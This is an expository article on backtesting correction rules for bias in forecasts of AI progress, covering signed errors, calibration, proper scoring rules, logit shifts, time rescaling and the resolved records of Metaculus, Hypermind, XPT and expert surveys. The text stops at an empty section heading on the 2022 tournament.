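# Backtesting corrections for bias in AI forecasts

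## Forecasts, signed errors and what a backtest does

People who forecast AI progress predict quantities such as the best score on a test by some date, or the year in which a capability will arrive. Their forecasts for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, have often been too low. One remedy is a correction rule, a fixed formula that adjusts a published forecast using parameters taken from past errors. A backtest tries such a rule on past questions whose answers the tester already has.

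In August 2021, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best AI model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, by the middle of 2022. The best model scored 50.3%. The crudest correction would be to add the 37.6-point shortfall to the next forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews the following round. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who had commissioned the forecasts, registered his own in July 2022, knowing about the miss. A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his distribution. Adding 37.6 points would have raised his central forecast above 107%, when the maximum score is 100%. The Hypermind crowd's new MATH forecast also had the outcome within its range, but its forecast for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, was again far too low. Raising the crowd's forecasts would therefore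 have helped on MMLU but had no obvious benefit on MATH. Testing whether raises help in general requires many such questions, a common measure of error, and questions that weren't used to choose the size of the raise.

### Three forms of forecast

The simplest AI forecast is a yes-or-no forecast, which gives the probability that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance that some model passes a stated threshold before a stated day. Forecasters can also spread their probability over a quantity, such as the best MATH score on June 30, or over a date, such as the day someone announces the first general AI system. A distribution over a date also contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline. For example, the share of it before January 1, 2030 is the probability that the event happens by the end of 2029.

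Metaculus, a forecasting website, takes a yes-or-no forecast as a number between 0.1% and 99.9%. For a quantity or a date, the user drags a slider to shape a bell curve, and can combine several weighted curves if one is not enough. The site publishes the median of the crowd's forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. In prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if the event occurs, and the price is used as an estimate of its probability. The way a site collects forecasts can distort them. One Hypermind participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, recalled that an earlier version of Hypermind capped how wide a distribution could be, which would leave more outcomes in the far tails than the forecasters intended.

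Tournaments gather forecasters for a limited time and often let them argue. In the XPT, a 2022 tournament on global risks, domain experts and superforecasters (generalists who had been accurate in earlier tournaments) gave forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and forecast again about three months later. The organisers asked about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks only for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not properly score those answers in 2023. Surveys usually ask each question once and report the median answer. A survey about dates can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a year. Anyone building a correction rule needs to know which format was used, because respondents may not give matching answers to both.

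### Signed error, bias and accuracy

The signed error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, with the sign flipped where necessary so that a positive error means AI progressed faster than forecast. For MATH in 2022, it was +37.6 points. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, so a 30% forecast of a breakthrough that then happens has a signed error of +0.7. The sign is flipped if "yes" means that progress stalled. It is also flipped for dates, because an earlier arrival means faster progress, so the signed error is the forecast date minus the actual date. If the forecast is a distribution, its median can be used as the forecast value.

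A signed error means little without the date of the forecast. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 2025. The community forecast recorded beside the result is 0.95, which is 0.002 above the actual score of 0.948. But the question had been open since December 2021, so forecasters had three years to watch scores rise.

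The other complication is that the outcome is usually the best *reported* score. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. The analysis attributes part of the gap to respondents who thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. Those respondents may have judged the technology correctly but underestimated companies' willingness to publish. A rule that treats the whole error as a misjudgment of the technology will wrongly adjust forecasts on questions where publication plays no part.

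A bias is a signed error whose average over many comparable questions is not zero. Accuracy is closeness to the outcome, whatever the direction of the miss. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two people forecast four benchmark scores, in percent:

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's signed error | Forecaster B | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | −20 | 35 | +5 |
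| 2 | 60 | 40 | +20 | 54 | +6 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | −20 | 46 | +4 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | +20 | 65 | +5 |

Forecaster A's errors average zero, so A has no bias, but every forecast misses by 20 points. Forecaster B is too low on every question, but only by 5 points on average, so B is much more accurate.

The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the signed errors, which is 0 + 400 for A and 25 + 0.5 for B. Adding a constant to every forecast can remove the first term but doesn't change the second, so it can remove nearly all of B's average squared error but none of A's.

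The best-known evidence on which of the two is closer to real forecasters comes from outside AI. *Bias, Information, Noise* is a statistical model built on a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It separates systematic bias from noise (random scatter in judgement) and from the information that forecasters extract. According to 2023 slides on the work from the business school INSEAD, reducing noise was the most consistent way to improve accuracy, though bias mattered more early on. Those tournaments dealt mainly with geopolitics, where no strong trend pushes every outcome the same way. Benchmarks do have such a trend, so bias may well account for more of the error in AI forecasts. If it doesn't, there will be little bias for a correction rule to remove.

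### Calibration and the percentile of the outcome

A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and about half of all outcomes land inside the 50% intervals. A forecaster whose medians are right on average but whose intervals are far too narrow is unbiased but poorly calibrated, and widening the intervals fixes this.

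The usual tool for checking is the percentile of the outcome: the share of the forecast distribution that lies below what happened. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution and $x$ the outcome, the percentile is

$$p = F(x).$$

If a bell-curve forecast for a benchmark score has mean 40 and standard deviation 10, an outcome of 60 is two standard deviations above the mean, so its percentile is 0.977. In Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts, the later outcomes fell at percentiles of 0.41 for MATH and 0.66 for MMLU, both unremarkable.

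Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. When they do not, the shape of their histogram hints at what is wrong. According to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a U shape points to distributions that are too narrow, a hump to ones that are too wide, and a triangle to bias. If AI forecasts run too low, the triangle rises towards 1. For small samples, Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the cumulative distribution of the percentiles, because a histogram with ten or twenty bins needs a lot of data. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, advise against formal tests of evenness in most applied settings because percentiles from related forecasts are often correlated.

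An even spread is also only limited evidence that forecasts are useful. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds, each time drawing a centre at random and then an outcome around it. An ideal forecaster knew the centre each time, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same broad distribution every round. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one. But the climatological intervals were much wider (4.65 units against 3.29), and the average CRPS, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.78 against 0.56. In much the same way, someone who forecast every benchmark from the historical spread of yearly gains would be hard to fault on calibration, but their forecasts would not be very useful.

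Another of their simulated forecasters, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, matters more for correction rules. It assigns each question at random to one of three students. One forecasts too high, one forecasts too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the distribution too wide. These faults cancel, so the pooled histogram is almost flat. A crowd that forecast too low on mathematics benchmarks and equally too high on robotics would look just as unbiased when pooled. A single correction set from the pooled errors would then be near zero and leave both groups of forecasts wrong.

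### Proper scores

A score can combine accuracy and calibration in one number, but the choice of formula matters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability placed on whatever happened, with higher scores better. Forecasting 17% for a six then scores 0.72 on average, while forecasting 5% scores 0.80, so the forecaster does better by misstating the odds. A proper score prevents this because its expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. In a backtest, an improper score could make a correction rule look good merely because it pushes probabilities towards the extremes.

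Three proper scores cover nearly all AI forecasts. They appear below in the lower-is-better form that scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* uses. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the signs, which often causes confusion when comparing results.

For a probability $p$ of yes and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, the Brier score is the squared error:

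$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

A forecast of 30% for something that happens scores $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the actual outcome:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln p \ \text{ if yes}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if no}.$$

The log score for the same 30% forecast is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. This score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong. For a distribution over a quantity, the score uses the density at the outcome instead of the probability.

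The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to quantities and dates. It treats the distribution as a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold $z$ ("will the result be at or below $z$?") and adds up the squared errors:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $x$ is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. A bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a closed form. With $u = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution and density,

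$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[u\,(2\Phi(u) - 1) + 2\varphi(u) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

For the forecast of 40 with standard deviation 10 and an outcome of 60, $u = 2$ and the score is about 14.5 points. A forecast of 40 with no spread would score its absolute error, 20, so including some uncertainty improved the score by about 5.5 points. The CRPS is in the units of the question, so scores in benchmark points, dollars and days can't be meaningfully averaged without rescaling. In an analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1.

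Scores also have no absolute meaning, because easier questions improve everyone's score. According to the same analysis, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. Corrected and uncorrected forecasts therefore need to be scored on exactly the same questions.

### Training questions and test questions

To run a backtest, the tester collects questions that have reached resolution (the official settling of a question, on a stated date and by stated criteria), along with the forecasts made beforehand. The tester uses the earlier questions, called training questions, to set the rule's parameters and holds back the later ones as test questions. The tester then freezes the rule, applies it to the test questions, and compares its scores with those of a baseline, the simple forecast that the rule must beat.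 The baseline is often the original, uncorrected forecast.

The separation is necessary because arithmetic partly guarantees a rule's success on its own training questions. Forecaster B ran 5 points low on average, so the natural rule is to add 5, which cuts B's average miss on the four questions in the table from 5 points to 0.5. Adding the average signed error to every forecast in any set leaves an average signed error of zero on that set and can never raise the average squared error there, even if the original bias was pure luck. Suppose B then forecasts 78 and 66 on two later questions, and the outcomes are 80 and 67. B has become more accurate, perhaps after noticing the earlier misses. The uncorrected forecasts miss by 1.5 points on average and the corrected ones by 3.5, a failure that only the later questions could reveal. The same logic applies to calibration, which the review *Forecasting*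 (2020) describes analysts checking with a histogram of percentiles over a test set. Weather researchers can use large test sets. Gneiting and colleagues judged their wind-speed methods on 5,136 forecasts, each for two hours ahead, whereas a benchmark question with a one-year horizon yields one outcome a year.

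## The forms a correction rule can take

Adding a fixed number of points to a forecast can push a benchmark score past 100%, so most correction rules adjust the forecast on another scale. Choosing a scale also involves guessing why the forecast was wrong.

### Shifting on the logit scale

A logit shift adds a constant $b$ to the logit of a forecast:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

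Adding a constant $b$ to a forecast's logit multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^b$. With $b = 0.69$ the odds double, so 30% becomes 46%, 5% becomes 9.5% and 90% becomes 94.7%. Percentage scores work the same way, with the score in place of $p$. The Hypermind crowd's 12.7% forecast for MATH and the 50.3% outcome are 1.94 logits apart. Adding 1.94 logits to a forecast of 70%, roughly Steinhardt's central forecast for the following year, gives 94%, which is below 100% but still about 25 points too high.

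For yes-or-no questions, the tester can choose $b$ so that the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. Election campaigns use this method to reconcile predictions about individual voters with the vote count, and Rosenman and Olivella (2021) analyse it in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*. Suppose five questions have forecasts of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, which add up to two expected events. If two happen, the rule changes nothing. If three happen, it multiplies every forecast's odds by 2.4, which is a large change to base on the outcome of one question.

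A shift never changes the order of the forecasts. It therefore suits forecasters who know which events are likelier but underestimate all of them by the same factor in odds. If the forecasts are too timid or too bold, the usual remedy is a slope, $\gamma$, which multiplies the logit before the shift:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Medical researchers make the same distinction. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* is a study of stroke patients. It recommends the shift alone when the outcome may be more or less common than the original model implied, and a slope when the original model may have been overfitted.

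A slope alone is a poor correction for underestimating AI. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) apply a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ to an AI system's forecasts, which turns 60% into 67% but 40% into 33%. They note that the correction worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%, as it does the 40% forecast if the event happens. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises such adjustments as ad hoc and uninformative beyond their size. The criticism also applies to a shift, because a fitted $b$ of 0.69 doesn't reveal whether forecasters ignored a trend or misread the question.

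### Coding the direction of a question

"Will any model pass 90% by December?" and "Will every model stay below 90% until December?" are about the same event. If a forecaster gives the first a 30% probability, a correction that doubles the odds raises it to 46%, so the second should fall from 70% to 54%. Doubling the odds of the second would instead raise it to 82%, and the two probabilities would add up to about 128%. Guthrie and Franck (2023) give the general instruction in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, which is to correct the probability of the event and then subtract the result from 1 to get the probability of the non-event.

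Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that even a correctly coded correction curve $f$ breaks the laws of probability if it depends only on the stated probability, unless it changes nothing. Suppose exactly one of $n$ equally likely outcomes will occur. Their corrected probabilities must add up to 1, so $f(1/n) = 1/n$. Any $k$ of the outcomes together must then have a corrected probability of $k/n$, so $f(k/n) = k/n$.

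A correction rule can avoid this problem by using what the event is as well as its forecast probability. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain too often, whose probabilities for rain should be lowered and whose probabilities for no rain should be raised. For AI forecasts, the tester labels each question by whether "yes" means faster or slower progress before looking at the outcomes. Questions with no clear direction, such as whether a government will require licences for AI models, have to be left out of the rule.

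### Benchmarks near their ceiling

At a forecast of 95%, doubling the odds adds only 2.4 points, and no shift can add more than 5. High forecasts may also already be too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compare their 2025 scenario, AI 2027, with what happened. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Doubling the odds would have raised their forecast to 94% and nearly doubled the error.

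Saturated benchmarks can also distort the fitting of a shift. The gap between 98% and 99% is 0.70 logits, about the same as the gap between 30% and 46%, so a trivial miss near the top counts as much as a serious one lower down. The logit also treats 100% as reachable. If faulty benchmark questions held the real maximum to 95%, the tester would have to divide scores by 0.95 before taking logits, and doubling the odds would raise an 85% forecast to 90% rather than 92%. But that maximum is another parameter, and forecasters may not know it in advance. A simpler option is to leave out forecasts above some cutoff. Selecting by outcome instead would let the answers influence the rule.

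### Rescaling time

For dates, let $F(t)$ be the forecast probability that an event happens within $t$ years of the forecast. A time rescaling replaces it with

$$F_k(t) = F(kt).$$

One correction rule divides every percentile of the date distribution by a factor $k$. Levermore (2023) tried factors of 1.2 and 1.5, in both directions, on 32 milestones from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks AI researchers when various capabilities will arrive. For generating a video from a photograph, the median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Dividing by 1.5 changes them to 3.3, 6.7 and 13.3 years.

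This rule fits forecasters who have the relative difficulty of the milestones right but whose timelines are all off by the same factor. A factor that moves a one-year median by four months moves a thirty-year median by ten years. To estimate $k$, the tester has to include the milestones that haven't arrived. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 had been met by February 2023, and a $k$ computed from those ten alone would reflect only the milestones that were met quickly.

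A pace multiplier, $m$, does the same to a scenario, which has a single date for each event instead of a distribution. If the scenario starts at $d_0$, an event dated $d$ moves to

$$d' = d_0 + \frac{d - d_0}{m}.$$

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In that scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 2.7 to 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they updated their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to December 2028.

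Applying one multiplier to every date assumes that progress people can't yet measure will keep the same pace as progress they can. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt this because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The multiplier also depends on how the predictions are aggregated. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

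### Two corrections for one event

A date distribution contains a probability for every deadline, so the same forecast can pass through two different rules. A log-logistic curve, a common choice for waiting times, passes exactly through the three answers on video generation:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/10)^{-\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 3.17.$$

It gives a 13% chance within 5.5 years. Correcting this as a date question with $k = 1.5$ raises the chance to 35%, and correcting it as a yes-or-no question by doubling the odds raises it to 23%.

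With the log-logistic curve, the two rules can agree, because rescaling time by $k$ is the same as a logit shift of $\beta \ln k$. *spsurv* (2020), on software for survival analysis, shows that this curve fits both frameworks. But $\beta$ depends on how spread out the forecast is, so one shift cannot match one $k$ for every forecaster. With other curves, one shift cannot match one $k$ across all deadlines even for a single forecaster. If the chance of arrival is constant over time and the median is ten years, $k = 1.5$ multiplies the odds by 1.5 for a one-year deadline and by 2.3 for a twenty-year one. The tester should correct the date distribution and read the probability for every deadline off the result.

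A correction rule should also account for time that has passed since the survey. If the event hasn't happened after eight years, a corrected median of 6.7 years is already in the past, so the forecast has to be conditional on those eight years having passed without it. For the video milestone, this gives a corrected median of 10.8 years after the survey, compared with 12.4 without the correction.

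### Remapping percentiles and widening

A percentile remapping corrects the whole distribution at once. The tester collects the percentiles at which past outcomes fell, estimates their cumulative distribution $G$, and replaces each new forecast $F$ with

$$F^*(y) = G(F(y)).$$

If past outcomes tended to land high, so that $G(p) = p^2$, the corrected median is the old 71st percentile. For the bell curve with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, the median moves from 40 to 45.4, and the central 80% interval moves from 27–53 to 35–56. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) estimates $G$ once from the raw percentiles and once with a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve. It then mixes both with a version that makes no correction, to guard against overfitting.

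The method does not model why forecasters erred, but it assumes that future percentiles will be distributed like past ones. Rumack and colleagues could use flu forecasts that each model had produced retrospectively, with the same method for every season. A human crowd cannot redo its 2021 forecasts with its current habits. Remapping also multiplies the original density by a factor, so any outcome that the forecaster gave no chance still has none afterwards.

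Widening without shifting, the remedy for unbiased but overconfident forecasters, stretches the distribution around its median $M$ by a factor $s$, so that

$$y' = M + s\,(y - M).$$

Widening the same bell curve by a factor of $s = 1.5$ keeps its median at 40 but stretches its central 80% interval from 27–53 to 21–59. An outcome of 60 moves from the 97.7th percentile to the 90.9th. If the real fault is bias, widening makes the misses look less surprising but doesn't correct the median.

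Some formulas that seem to widen a distribution also shift it. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) applies a one-parameter rule to economists' inflation forecasts over nine bins. One economist had put 65% of the probability in the first five bins, and the rule cut that to 40%, which moved the median from the fifth bin to the sixth. This happened because the rule pulls cumulative probabilities towards 1/9, the share of one bin. Pulling them towards 1/2 would have left 59% in the first five bins and the median in the fifth.

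### Averaging with a trend

The last rule combines the forecast $x$ with a trend extrapolation $T$:

$$x' = w\,x + (1-w)\,T.$$

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes this operation as contraction towards a pivot, which here is the trend. It suits forecasters who pay too little attention to the trend. Unlike a shift, it doesn't change forecasts that already match the trend, and it lowers forecasts above the trend.

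The correction depends on the form of the trend as well as the weight $w$. A straight line through the 2022 and 2023 MATH scores, 50.3% and 69.6%, gives 89% for 2024 and an impossible 108% for 2025. A straight line in logits gives 84% and 92%. With $w = 0.5$, a 75% forecast for 2024 becomes 82% under the first trend and 79% under the second.

### Fitting curves to survey answers

ESPAI respondents give three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Computing $F(kt)$ requires an assumption about the probabilities between and beyond those points. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated probability instead of fitting a curve. For writing good Python code, the median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years, so the forecast at 5.5 years counted as 10%. A straight line between the points gives 24%. Applying a correction of $k = 1.5$ raises the straight-line forecast to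 40% but leaves the rounded-down forecast at 10%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the gamma distribution used in earlier ESPAI analyses has only two parameters, so it can't always pass through the three points a respondent gives. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, odds 777 times as high. A correction rule that uses the tail of such a curve corrects a probability the respondent never gave. Adamczewski's replacement curves pass through all three points.

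For the pooled result, though, the choice of curve made hardly any difference. Switching from the mean to the median of respondents' probabilities mattered much more, and so did the wording of the question. Levermore reports that the median respondent said 10 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, but 27.5% when asked for the probability within 10 years. The odds differ by a factor of 2.6, more than the doubling in the examples here, so a rule fitted to one wording shouldn't be applied to answers to the other.

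### How many questions, and whose forecasts

The table gives the rough number of resolved questions each rule needs. Except in the percentile row, this is the number at which a correction of the stated size would be two standard errors from no correction if the questions were independent. Benchmark questions often aren't independent, so the real requirements are higher.

| Rule | Size of correction | Questions needed | Conditions |
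|---|---|---|---|
| Logit shift, yes-or-no | odds doubled | 40, or 175 | forecasts near 30%, or near 5% |
| Logit shift, scores | odds doubled | 8 | errors scatter by one logit |
| Time rescaling | $k = 1.5$ | 12 | all events have arrived; waits scatter by a factor of two |
| Pace multiplier | $m = 0.75$ | 23 | same scatter |
| Widening | $s = 1.5$ | 12 | no bias; bell-curve errors |
| Average with a trend | $w = 0.5$ | 16 | forecast and trend differ by as much as outcomes scatter |
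| Percentile remapping | any shape | 150, or 300 | beta curve, or raw percentiles |

The last row comes from Rumack and colleagues, who found that remapping began to help the average flu model at about those numbers. Fitting a correction to yes-or-no questions takes many of them, because each one provides only a single bit of data, and an event forecast at 5% that doesn't happen provides very little information. Borrowing a parameter avoids the need for this data. Alur and colleagues took $\sqrt{3}$ from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it, to avoid overfitting their own benchmarks.

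Separate rules for separate groups multiply these requirements, but one rule for everyone can be wrong. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters in that 2022 tournament put the arrival of advanced AI at 2060, and the domain experts, of whom there were only nine, put it at 2046. Those are waits of 38 and 24 years, so whatever the true date is, the superforecasters' $k$ will be about 1.6 times the experts', and a single $k$ cannot be right for both. The forecasts in AI 2027 needed correcting in the opposite direction from the Hypermind crowd's benchmark forecasts.

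The medical guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* allows a separate shift or slope for a particular population, but only after researchers have measured how the original model performs there. The finest grouping is one rule per forecaster, which can be unstable. In Han and Budescu's data, for two economists forecasting the same inflation figure in the same quarter, the best-fitting parameter was 0.62 for one, which spreads probability out, and 3.91 for the other, which concentrates it.

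## The resolved AI questions and the errors they show

A logit shift for yes-or-no questions needs 40 to 175 resolved questions, and a percentile remapping needs 150 or more. Among public collections of AI forecasts, only Metaculus's comes near those numbers, and only if the tester counts questions about export bans and company funding alongside questions about what AI can do.

Three reviews examine the Metaculus record. A July 2021 review covers 64 resolved questions, and a 2023 review by Metaculus staff covers 152. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers prize questions that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019.

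The other collections are much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the AI results of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on global risks. Since summer 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with outcomes. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, also reported a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, a later round of the ESPAI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran the same winter.

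| Source | Forecasts made | Resolved AI questions | Forecasters | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ESPAI, judged by Levermore | 2016 | 32 milestones, 10 met by February 2023 | AI researchers | No clear direction |
| July 2021 review of Metaculus | Before July 2021 | 64 | Metaculus users | Weak signs of expecting too much progress |
| Metaculus | Up to 2023 | 152 | Metaculus users | Not measured |
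| Prieto | Commissioned 2019, resolved by June 2023 | 69 of 111 | Metaculus users, for prizes | None overall; benchmarks too low, compute and paper counts too high |
| Hypermind, in *AI forecasting two years in* | August 2021 and August 2022 | 4 (MATH and MMLU, twice) | Paid crowd | Too low on three, in range on one |
| XPT, from the Forecasting Research Institute | June to October 2022 | 4 | Superforecasters and domain experts | Too low, superforecasters most of all |
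| AI Digest survey, from Dean and Lifland and Epoch AI | November 2024 to January 2025 | Several benchmarks | 421 respondents | Close on most; Cybench too low |
| 2024 survey, from Todd | December 2024 | 1 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | Far too slow |
| AI 2027, judged by Lifland and Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Its predictions for 2025 | The scenario's authors | Too fast |
| LEAP, from Todd | Summer 2025 to May 2026 | 5, four of them beaten before their due date | Experts, superforecasters, public | Too low |

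The three Metaculus reviews share questions, so their question counts can't be added together. The reviews also took the crowd's forecast at different times. The 2021 review used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, Metaculus averaged the forecast over the whole life, and Prieto used the forecast at closing. Forecasters usually know more by closing, so a rule fitted to closing forecasts may be too weak for forecasts on newly opened questions.

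### The Metaculus questions

Of the 64 questions in the 2021 review, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The median forecaster's probabilities for these added up to 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened, an average signed error of −0.16. If those probabilities had been right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would have happened about 2.5% of the time. With the lower probabilities given by the most sceptical quarter of forecasters, this rises to 25%. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated, which makes a low count less surprising still. The results are therefore weak evidence of excess optimism, and most of the questions ran for less than three months.

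On the 16 numeric questions, eight outcomes were above the forecast and eight were below. Only two outcomes, both counts of published papers, fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where a calibrated crowd would have had about eight. Widening the distributions would have improved these forecasts, but shifting them all up or down would not have.

The remaining seven asked for a date, and six of them resolved earlier than the crowd expected. This is weak evidence that forecasters generally predicted dates that were too late, because 34 other date questions were still open and, as with the milestones of the 2016 survey, the first to resolve are those whose events came early. The crowd's own distributions gave eleven of the 41 date questions at least a 25% chance of having resolved by then. Those probabilities implied at least 5.75 resolutions among the eleven, but only four had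 resolved.

Metaculus's review measured the accuracy of the forecasts but didn't separate misses that were too fast from those that were too slow. It covered about 24,000 forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. On the yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. On the other 88, its average CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

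The site also computes a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which is in effect a correction rule already in use. It gives more weight to people with good records, then pushes the result towards the extremes to offset crowds' tendency to be underconfident. It improved the score on yes-or-no questions from 0.207 to 0.182 but worsened the CRPS on continuous questions from 0.096 to 0.103. In the discussion under the review, Metaculus staff explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions it forecast worst, so sharpening its forecasts increased those errors.

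Prieto's study is the most useful of the three for a correction rule because it was designed to find the direction of error. It covers 69 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and Prieto reversed the scale wherever a lower number meant faster progress. The study measures the percentile at which each outcome fell within the forecast. Over all the questions, these percentiles were spread evenly enough that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no sign of bias.

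That test has limited power with 69 questions. It detects a bias only when the cumulative distribution of the percentiles differs from that of an even spread by more than about 0.16. If the crowd's forecasts had been low enough to put the typical outcome at the 63rd percentile, the expected difference would be around 0.15, and the test would miss the bias about half the time.

The even spread also concealed opposite errors. The questions fell into four categories:

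- On benchmark scores, the crowd expected too little progress.
- On computing power, such as the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it expected too much.
- It also expected too many papers in various branches of machine learning.
- On economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, it was slightly too optimistic, but by no more than chance could explain.

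The same thing happens in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, where the three students' errors cancel in the pooled histogram. A single correction fitted to all 69 questions would have been close to zero, leaving the benchmark forecasts too low and the compute forecasts too high. Forecasts that are calibrated overall may commonly be biased in particular areas. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, published in October 2026, found that forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

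The benchmark category's 95% interval for the average percentile does not overlap with those for compute or papers, and overlaps with the economic one by only two percentage points. A regression gave p-values below 0.01 for all three differences. But both analyses treat the questions as independent, and a few large language models may have caused most of the benchmark surprises. Prieto also doubts that some of the other questions have much to do with AI progress. The supercomputers in the compute questions mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. Paper counts over six months may follow conference deadlines more than the growth of a field.

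A tester who responds by dropping the questions on compute and paper counts is choosing the question set after seeing the errors. The defensible approach is to decide which questions concern AI capability before looking at the errors, and then accept the direction of the errors on those questions, whatever it is.

Prieto found no relation between the log score and the time from a question's closing to its resolution, even after allowing for category. This does not support a correction that grows with the horizon, although accuracy can stay level while the bias changes. Prieto also found that when outcomes fell below the crowd's median, more than half fell below its 10th percentile, compared with the fifth expected from a calibrated crowd. Lowering the medians would have helped on these questions, but the distributions were also far too narrow.

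Prieto also looked at 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020 that a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered. There was no evidence of bias in either direction. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, the best-fitting slope on the logit scale is about 2.1, meaning that the forecasts were too timid. But 23 questions are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 1.0 (no correction) to 6.9.

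### The 2022 tournament

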